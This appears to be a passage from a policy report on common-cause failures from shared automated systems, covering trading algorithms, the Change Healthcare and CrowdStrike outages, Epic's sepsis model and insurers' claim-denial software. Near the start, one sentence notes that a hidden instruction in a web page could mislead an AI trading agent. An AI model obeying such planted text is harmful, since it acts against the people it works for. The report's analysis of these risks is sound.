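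These controls do not fix a common-cause failure. If dozens of brokers rented the same faulty router, pre-trade limits could cap their losses, but their customers would all lose access to the market at once.

### How far trading rules resemble AI agents

The mutual fund's algorithm resembled an AI agent in that it was formally granted the autonomy to pursue a goal through many steps without further approval. It then kept following its instructions literally after circumstances had changed. A human trader might have noticed that the buyers had gone and slowed down. A capable AI agent might do so as well, so the flash crash is weak evidence that AI agents would repeat this particular mistake.

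AI agents can fail in ways that the older programs could not. A false headline or an instruction hidden in a web page could mislead an agent that processes such text, but Knight's router did not take news or web pages as input. The router's behaviour was also easier to test. The SEC found that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that its counter no longer worked. An agent built on a language model may respond differently when the same situation is worded differently, so passing a test gives less assurance about what it will do next.

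Language models are also usually far slower than high-frequency traders, which react in thousandths of a second. AI agents are therefore more likely to act like the mutual fund or the small investors, choosing what to sell and leaving faster programs to carry out the trades. Their numbers could still make them important. Wang and Saxena cite a report by the retail broker Robinhood that it had more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. A broker's limit on each account would do little if many of those agents decided to sell the same share at once.

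The way shocks spread through markets is more likely to carry over from 2010. The firms that stand between buyers and sellers still have limited capacity, and arbitrage still links the prices of futures, funds and shares. Heavy selling could strain that system whether it came from a simple rule, a crowd of people or AI agents.

AI trading agents also need limits that do not depend on their own judgement. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for such agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research projects, and a US broker would still have to apply its own controls to any orders they sent, but Knight had the same duty in 2012 and did not meet it.

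## The Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike outages of 2024

Two outages disrupted US health care in 2024, though AI did not cause either. In February, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes bills and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and most of its services went offline for weeks. In July, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers at hospitals, banks, airlines and other organisations. Both suppliers had thousands of customers, as a widely used AI model would, whereas Knight Capital's faulty code ran only at Knight.

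### From a billing company to the pharmacy counter

Change Healthcare is a clearinghouse, a company that forwards hospitals' claims (their bills for treating insured patients) to the right insurers and returns the insurers' answers. Hospitals also used Change to check whether patients had insurance and to ask insurers to approve treatments in advance.

Estimates of Change Healthcare's market share vary with what is measured. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned* puts it at 15 billion claims a year, nearly 40% of the US total. The Spokesman-Review gives a figure of half of all medical claims, which comes from the Justice Department's failed attempt to stop UnitedHealth Group from buying the company in 2022. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that Change processed about 6% of all payments (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). These figures can all be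 roughly right, because a company can process a large share of claims but a small share of the payments for them. But the 6% figure greatly understates how many organisations needed Change to get paid.

The criminals used stolen login details to enter through a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication. Nine days later, on 21 February, they encrypted Change's files and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth did not yet know how they had got in, so it disconnected Change's data centres from everyone else. This worked like a kill switch and apparently contained the malware, which Witty said never spread beyond Change. But it also cut off every customer at once, which turned an attack on one company into a common-cause failure for thousands.

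Pharmacies quickly noticed the Change Healthcare outage. IQVIA's *Monitoring the Cyberattack* (2024) explains that a pharmacy sends each claim through a "switch" to the patient's insurer, which either rejects it or approves it and sets the patient's share of the price. Only some pharmacies had a backup switch. UnitedHealth confirmed that 90% of the country's 70,000 pharmacies had to change how they processed claims, according to the pharmacists' trade body NCPA (2024). Witty said that by 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the service could process claims again.

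NCPA's *The Impact of CHC Cyberattack on North Carolina Patients and Community Pharmacy* (2024) collects reports from late April of patients who still went without medicines or paid much more because they could not use the schemes that normally cover part of their costs. The reports came from members of a trade body that wanted relief, so they show what happened to some patients but not how many were affected.

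### Hospitals that could treat but not bill

Hospitals could keep treating patients, but many could not bill for it. In March 2024, the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) gave results from nearly 1,000 hospitals, of which 94% reported a financial impact and 82% an effect on cash flow. More than a third of the hospitals with cash-flow problems said over half of their revenue was affected, which works out to about 27% of all respondents. Nearly 60% of those hospitals with cash-flow problems put the impact at $1 million a day or more. HFMA's *Congressional hearings on the Change Healthcare cyberattack* describes a Wyoming hospital with a backlog of 17,000 claims worth $20 million after 26 days.

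Patient care suffered mostly because of delays in paperwork. In the association's survey, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on care, and nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting treatment because insurers took longer to approve it. The hospitals were reporting on themselves, and those in trouble had more reason to reply. The association was also campaigning for federal help at the time. The survey is therefore better evidence of what kinds of problems arose than of how common they were.

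Payment records give firmer evidence of the financial effect on hospitals. *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025) describes research on nearly 4,400 hospitals led by Hannah Neprash, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota. Among hospitals that received federal emergency funding, revenue from Medicare, the government insurance programme mainly for older people, fell by an average of 66% in the first six weeks compared with a year earlier. Those hospitals made up only 11% of the total and had asked for help, so the average hospital probably lost less. Their Medicare revenue rose above its 2023 level in April and May, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare cyberattack relief funding lacked consistency*, so much of the missing money was delayed rather than lost.

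A late payment can still close a hospital that has no savings. The hospital stops paying its staff and suppliers, and they get into difficulty too. Emergency loans helped prevent the harm from spreading this way, as outside investors' money had done at Knight. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, paid over $2.55 billion to more than 4,200 hospitals and similar providers, and about $717 million to doctors and equipment suppliers. It had recovered over 96% of this by June. UnitedHealth's interest-free loans reached $8.5 billion, of which providers had repaid $3.2 billion by November, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse*.

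Federal payments did not always match hospitals' losses, because CMS based each payment on 30 days of a hospital's usual Medicare income. *CMS Overpaid Many Hospitals After Change Healthcare Cyberattack, While Hundreds Missed Out* (Asser, 2025) reports from Neprash's study that the median hospital in the programme received $314,302 more than it had lost, while about a third of participants lost more than they received. Another 312 hospitals had meaningful losses but received nothing. These were more often rural or independent. The programme helped only hospitals that applied, and small ones with few administrators may have been too busy sending paper claims to do so.

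How long the outage lasted depends on what counts as recovery. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024) says most of Change's systems were back by late April 2024, but KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024) dates the return of the full clearinghouse to November. Customers could also take longer to recover than their supplier. *Cybersecurity Lessons From the Change Healthcare Attack* (Neprash, Dameff and Tully, 2024) cites an informal survey in which 85% of doctors still had trouble submitting claims or receiving payment for them nearly two months after the attack.

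Nobody has yet measured the harm to patients' health well. Becker's Hospital Review's *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care* reports that one hospital technology executive told a congressional hearing about patients who could not fill prescriptions or were looking for ways to pay for chemotherapy. There is better evidence on attacks against hospitals themselves. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two emergency departments near a hospital group that was under attack for a month. The two departments' computers worked normally, but ambulance arrivals and waiting times rose, and more people left without seeing a doctor. Because the disruption spread through patients, a second computer supplier would not have helped the neighbouring departments, though extra staff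 might have.

The theft of personal data caused further harm. Change's estimate of the number of people affected rose from a placeholder of 500 to 100 million, then 190 million, and finally 192.7 million, according to Nixon Peabody's *Change Healthcare cybersecurity breach impact on healthcare providers* (2025). That is more than half the US population. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but Witty told the House committee that he could not rule out that the criminals had kept copies.

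The attack had cost UnitedHealth about $2 billion by November 2024, according to TechRadar's *Huge US healthcare payment network finally restored after ransomware attack* (2024). The federal health department opened an investigation in 2024 but had announced no enforcement action by November 2025. Nebraska's attorney general sued, and HIPAA Journal reports that the court allowed the case to proceed.

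### One faulty file on millions of computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors a company's computers for signs of attack. It runs deep inside the Windows operating system, so an error in Falcon can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a small file describing new threats for Falcon to detect. The file triggered a programming error, and computers that loaded it crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows machines.

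Withdrawing the file did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed, because a machine that fails every time it starts usually cannot stay online long enough to download a repair. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that someone had to work on each computer directly, which took some organisations days.

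Customers had also given up the chance to test this file before it arrived. Many companies set Falcon to delay new versions of the program until other customers had used them for a while, but that setting did not cover threat files, because a delay could leave a computer open to a new attack. Customers had formally granted autonomy to a simple piece of software. This arrangement had worked well for years, and it let one supplier change millions of machines within minutes.

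The CrowdStrike outage disrupted some hospitals much more than others. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments. Its staff could read electronic patient records but not add to them, according to an internal email quoted in Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024). St. Joseph's Health said the outage had affected its computers but not its patient care, the research firm Advisory Board (2024) reported.

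Health care and banking had the largest estimated dollar losses from the CrowdStrike outage. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which covers the 500 largest US companies by revenue except Microsoft, estimates direct losses of $1.938 billion for health care and $1.149 billion for banking. Together the two sectors took 57% of the loss but earned only 20% of the group's revenue. Manufacturers, whose revenue was much larger, lost $36 million. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey likewise considered finance much more vulnerable than manufacturing.

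But airlines rank first if the losses are counted per company, with the six airlines losing an average of $143 million each. The health care total includes insurers and drug wholesalers but leaves out most US hospitals, which are non-profit or public and so do not appear on a list of large corporations. Parametrix sells insurance against this kind of interruption and published its estimate five days after the outage, so the figures are best read as rough.

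CrowdStrike's market share was a poor guide to how many large firms the outage would affect. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) notes that CrowdStrike had about 15% of the security software market, yet the outage affected roughly 75% of the largest health care companies and banks. Large firms may have been more likely to buy CrowdStrike's Falcon software, and the outage could affect a firm even if only some of its computers ran it.

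### Measuring the outage from outside

A year later, Tully and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of the outage's effect on US hospitals. They used a system they had already built to detect ransomware attacks, which checked hospitals' internet services every few hours. One scan counted how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded and flagged a drop of at least two standard deviations from the previous fortnight's average. A second tested whether the connections that hospitals use to exchange patient records were working. The researchers compared the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side.

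The researchers found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The record-exchange connections failed about 6 times a day before the outage and 128 times on the day itself. Most of the disruptions they timed ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days. Four researchers then tried to work out what each of 1,098 disrupted services did, and linked 239 to patient care, including tools for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

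CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). It objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether they used CrowdStrike or Windows, or whether the services had really failed. That is a fair criticism of claims about any particular hospital. Some of the failures could also have come from a separate fault in Microsoft's cloud that began the evening before. Even so, a twenty-fold jump in a single day does not look like chance. The 34% is less certain, partly because the researchers reported a comparison with ordinary days only for the record-exchange connections. The sample also included only hospitals that use record software from Epic Systems.

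The study measured services, not patients, so it cannot show that anyone was harmed. According to the study, no US organisation could monitor such failures across hospitals in near real time. A supervisor might therefore learn of a shared failure from news reports.

### Why the two outages needed different backups

Both outages were common-cause failures, but a hospital preparing for one would not have been ready for the other. Change's customers had working computers but no clearinghouse to send their claims to. They needed a second clearinghouse and enough cash for several weeks. Competing clearinghouses were available in principle, and Witty said UnitedHealth pushed work to them. But 67% of the hospitals in the March survey found it difficult or very difficult to switch, and only a small minority said their workarounds had been fully successful. A hospital that signs a contract after an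 outage begins still needs weeks to set up connections and test them with each insurer.

The July outage disabled customers' own computers, so neither cash nor a contract with another security firm would have restarted them. A hospital would have done better with some computers that did not run CrowdStrike's Falcon software, paper forms that staff knew how to use, and enough technicians to visit every ward. CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the faulty file to a small group of customers first. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such files.

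Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike. Other customers mostly bore their own costs, and Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses at large companies. A supplier that does not pay for its customers' losses has less reason to spend money preventing them. Partly for this reason, EU financial law now places some critical technology suppliers under direct supervision.

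### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The nearest equivalent in medical AI is a model that Epic Systems offered to the many US hospitals using its patient-record software. Every few minutes, the model scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment, and alerted staff if the score was high. Staff still decided what to do, so the model had a low level of autonomy. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large independent test of its accuracy had appeared.

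In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. When comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

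Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. Results also depend on how researchers define sepsis, and these came from a single hospital system. But later tests found a similar weakness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when every score from a hospital stay was counted, but 62% of the time when only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. Some of the model's apparent skill came from information, such as a test order, that existed because doctors already suspected sepsis.

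A weak predictor can still be useful if staff respond to it well. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth in Ohio, published in 2022, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when alerts went to doctors and pharmacists, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care. Epic overhauled the model in 2022, changing how it defined the start of sepsis and advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. The 2021 results therefore don't measure the performance of the version hospitals use now. Local training should make hospitals less likely to share exactly the same errors, but each hospital then needs the skills to check its own version.

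The pandemic showed how a shared model can go wrong in many places at once. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first Covid cases at hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the daily share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts were for patients who really were in danger. But the alerts reached nurses and doctors when they had little attention to spare, and frequent alerts encourage nominal review. The University of Michigan turned its alerts off in April 2020.

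### If many hospitals or banks rely on a few models

Michigan could switch off the sepsis alerts because its doctors still knew how to recognise sepsis. Change's customers could not send claims to insurers electronically without a clearinghouse. AI models may therefore be easier to do without than a clearinghouse at first, but this advantage shrinks as they are given more autonomy. If a bank lets an AI agent handle loan applications and then cuts the team that used to handle them, it loses its manual backup. The remaining employees may have spent a year approving the agent's work and be out of practice at doing it themselves.

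A bank that reaches a language model over the internet may be able to switch to a rival's within hours, whereas a computer disabled by the CrowdStrike update needed a technician to repair it in person. Checking the replacement is harder, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions and approve loans that the old one would have refused. A model built into a hospital's record system is harder to replace, since the hospital would have to connect a competitor's product to records that another company controls. If many customers switched at once, the remaining suppliers also might not have enough computing capacity to serve them all.

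Customers knew within hours that Change was offline or that Falcon had crashed their computers. A decline in a model's ability to detect sepsis or fraud is harder to notice, because the model keeps producing scores and each hospital or bank sees only its own cases. Staged release, the best remedy for CrowdStrike's problem, is also less effective for models. It works if a fault appears quickly in the first group, but it could take months to notice that a new version of a model misses slightly more cases. The checks would need to compare the model's scores with what later happened to patients or borrowers, preferably across several organisations.

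Organisations also need to know which suppliers they depend on. Neprash, Dameff and Tully write that many of the doctors who could not submit claims in 2024 had never heard of Change Healthcare. Organisations could similarly depend on an AI model without knowing it. A hospital might buy a note-taking tool from one company and a billing tool from another, unaware that both send their text to the same language model. If that model failed, both tools would stop working at the same time.

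## Insurers' claim algorithms and the weakening of human review

Many US states require health insurers to have a company doctor review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Some insurers use software to pick out claims for refusal or to predict how much care a patient needs. Insurers say this software cannot refuse care by itself, unlike the AI system that Utah has let renew prescriptions. Patients suing three of the largest insurers say that in practice the software does refuse care, because the people who review its output have too little time or freedom to disagree.

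### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") is much simpler than modern AI. It compares bills with a list of the tests and treatments that the insurer accepts for particular illnesses. If a bill doesn't match, the system marks it for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Regulators told ProPublica, which investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that they expect medical directors to examine patients' records and use their own expertise. But former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening a file. One recalled that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

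According to Cigna's internal records, its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours for all the doctors combined. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. A patient can still end up with the bill. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a Maryland man's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned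 the decision seven months after the test.

Many of these claims had not received careful human review before PxDx either. Processing a refusal by hand could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many of the cheaper bills. In 2014 it was paying for every use of a certain nerve test without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per refusal. PxDx therefore turned some automatic approvals into automatic refusals. This made the doctor's signature important, because insurers often need a doctor's review to refuse a bill on medical grounds, though not to pay it.

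In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people paid less attention as the session went on. If the former employees are right, Cigna designed its system without ever expecting doctors to read the files. A former executive who helped conceive the system said his team suspected it fell in a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved the idea. Managers had chosen to rely on the software, although on paper the doctors still made every decision.

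### Pressure to follow nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that, according to Becker's in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the company renamed Home & Community Care in 2024. Its main customers are Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that the government pays to provide Medicare benefits. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of the industry, explains that the tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts a number of days.

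A prediction like this could help a family plan for the patient's return home, but the dispute is over whether naviHealth treated it as a limit on coverage. For one patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019, the tool projected 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day. That match could be a coincidence, or the prediction could have been accurate.

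The reported pressure on staff is more worrying. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected length, and employees who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target may have applied to an average across many patients, which would allow some exceptions, but an employee who had already approved several stays longer than projected would still have a reason to cut the next one short.

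UnitedHealth disputes this account. In *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025), its insurance business said that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that the tool suggests care and helps to plan it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) records the company's objection that it was a "faulty premise" to say nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and leaves that question for later in the case.

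### What the denial rates show

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), written by the Democratic majority's staff, drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It focused on prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover care before the patient receives it. Between 2019 and 2022, UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care in facilities after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7%. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the figures that insurers had to publish did not show the increase.

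The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) published more recent figures in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and its companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The figures cover 19 companies in June 2024. Those companies had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to the medical association PALTmed (2026).

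| Type of facility | UnitedHealthcare refusals, 2019 | UnitedHealthcare refusals, 2022 | Refusals at 19 companies, June 2024 | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4% | 12.6% | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 43.6% | 71.4% | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term hospital | 53.7% | 83.7% | 65% | 36% | 36% |

UnitedHealthcare's annual refusals of care at skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000. The first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare was 2022. The timing fits the claim that nH Predict drove the refusals, but refusal rates rose more at rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, by about 28 and 30 percentage points, than at nursing facilities, where they rose by 11. UnitedHealth gave the Minnesota court a declaration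 that naviHealth does not use the tool for those hospitals, and the judge accepted this for the purposes of her order. Something besides nH Predict must therefore have contributed, unless naviHealth used the tool differently in those years.

These rates also measure refusals to admit patients, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending coverage for patients already in a facility. A January 2022 presentation described naviHealth staff using nH Predict to "determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay, which would connect the tool to admissions. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made those decisions.

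Tests of another UnitedHealthcare tool show how hard it can be to tell whether human review has improved or become nominal. In 2021 the company tried a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. The minutes of an internal meeting recorded faster handling and more refusals, and attributed the extra refusals to evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be true, but staff might also have become suspicious of any request the model hadn't approved. The company could have checked by asking doctors who hadn't seen the model's output to judge a sample of the extra refusals.

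Refusals can also rise without an algorithm. Humana's refusal rate for long-term hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught reviewers how to explain refusals. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used predictive tools. Humana's refusal rate for nursing facilities rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 13.5% in June 2024, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

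### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports and social media posts have turned the first figure into a claim that the AI has a "90% error rate". Out of 1,000 refusals, though, there would be only two appeals, and nobody would know how many of the other 998 refusals were mistakes. The reversal rate could overstate the error rate among all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or understate it, because very ill patients with no family to help them may have strong cases and never appeal.

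In the inspector general's figures for nursing facilities, patients or their doctors appealed 180 out of 1,000 refusals and won 171 of those appeals. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 unappealed refusals were correct, to 99%, if none were.

Even the 17% figure depends on every reversal having corrected a mistake. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, offers another explanation. If an insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there damages the insurer's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny many requests and reverse the denial whenever someone appeals. A reversal then wouldn't prove that the patient needed the care, though the practice would still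 be worrying.

Insurers face the same quality ratings when they refuse rehabilitation or long-term hospital care, yet they reversed far fewer of those refusals. Fear of the independent reviewer therefore can't fully explain the 95% reversal rate for nursing facilities. However, insurers have more reason to defend refusals of long-term hospital care, because a stay costs Medicare an average of $43,000, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility. Becker's reported in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility refusals. That rate is high enough that the company's first reviews deserve at least an outside check.

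Checking a sample of all refusals, including those that nobody appealed, gives a much better estimate of how many were wrong. The inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's rules, which amounts to about 85,000 wrongful refusals over the whole year. The rate for nursing facilities in 2024 could be very different, because the 13% figure is five years older and covers many types of care.

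The nursing-facility data also suggest a risk of common-cause failure, because naviHealth handled half of all requests across the 19 companies. It refused 14% of them, while insurers handling their own requests refused 11% and other contractors refused 9%. If one of naviHealth's rules is wrong, patients at several insurers could lose care for the same reason, and changing insurer might not help them. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed the requested care by five to six days on average. This can also harm hospitals, because a patient may occupy a hospital bed while waiting.

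### Doctors who follow wrong AI advice

Recent experiments suggest that qualified reviewers can miss a machine's mistakes. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT that they could consult or ignore. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Half saw the original suggestions, and half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

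The comparison group had good AI advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap comes from help that the other doctors did not get. The trial was also small, but its result agrees with a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced group graded 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group graded 82% and 46% correctly, so even they got more than half wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

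These doctors were making diagnoses and faced no discipline for disagreeing with a computer. An insurer's reviewer with a target to meet may do worse, although checking a request against a written rule is often easier than diagnosing an illness from scratch. Insurers could test their own reviewers by planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks.

### Lawsuits over a promise of human review

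The families of two deceased patients brought the case against UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. The complaint says UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on those points. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

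If the plaintiffs can show that the doctors merely passed on the software's answer, UnitedHealth may have broken a contractual promise even if many of the refusals were medically justified. The promise is a fragile protection for patients, however, because an insurer could rewrite it in next year's documents.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, how much the company expected to save, and how it evaluated the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the tool's source code or data. The records it must hand over could settle much of the dispute about pressure on reviewers, since the order also covers the years before the company began using the tool.

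The possible cost to UnitedHealth depends heavily on who counts as harmed. The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance that did not include the promised human review. On that theory, people could claim money even if UnitedHealthcare never refused them care. In August 2026 the company asked to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, which the plaintiffs said it had raised far too late. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for class-action status and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

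Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict. In the case against Cigna, patients asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The request does not establish whether Cigna did anything wrong.

### Rules that require a person

Medicare's rules allow insurers to use AI but not to let it replace an individual assessment. Since January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer has been allowed to refuse to cover care in a particular type of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. In a memo the following month, the agency that runs Medicare said AI could help predict how long a patient would stay, but decisions about medical need had to rest on that patient's own circumstances. The Senate subcommittee objected that the memo did not explain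 how to stop the prediction from influencing the reviewer. The agency had also turned down requests to make insurers report the software and people involved in each decision, saying the effort outweighed the benefit.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another suitably qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and requires that person to consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. An AI tool may not base its decision solely on data about other patients. A reviewer who signs batches of refusals without opening the files would probably violate this law. But it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to report how often reviewers overrule the software, so a regulator could struggle to detect a doctor who opens each file but automatically agrees with it. The law also gives little protection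 to Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

The federal government is bringing AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which has rarely required prior authorisation. Its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to review requests for a limited set of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse borderline cases, though their pay also depends on the quality of their decisions. WISeR will be a useful test of human review if Medicare publishes how often the clinicians disagree with the software and the results of independent checks on refusals that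 nobody appealed.

### Hospitals' software against insurers' software

Hospitals have begun using AI too, to suggest billing codes and draft appeals. In theory this could create a feedback loop in which a hospital's software finds more to bill for, the insurer's software becomes stricter, and the hospital responds with more detailed records and more appeals.

The Senate documents contain evidence for parts of this loop. Early results from a naviHealth programme in Georgia recorded "changes in provider behavior" after it began overseeing home care, so care providers adapted to an insurer's controls. The documents also show that in December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but the subcommittee noted that this could mean correcting only the mistakes likely to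 be challenged.

None of this shows that AI systems on both sides are driving each other's behaviour. The care providers in Georgia may have changed their habits without any AI, and the UnitedHealthcare emails describe plans rather than a finished tool. Rising bills and refusals could have other causes, such as sicker patients or pressure on profits. To establish a feedback loop, researchers would need to know when particular hospitals and insurers changed their software, and test whether each change altered the other side's behaviour, using similar organisations that had changed nothing as a comparison.

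Better appeal software might reduce refusals. At the 2024 rates for nursing facilities, about 17% of refusals were overturned on appeal, so 83% stood. If software made appeals easy enough that patients challenged 80% of refusals, and 95% of appeals still succeeded, only 24% of refusals would stand. An insurer would then save much less by refusing first and waiting for objections. It could respond by refusing fewer requests or by fighting appeals it used to concede. If it fought them, hospitals and insurers would both spend more on software, and patients would wait longer for a decision.

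## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the FDA's position

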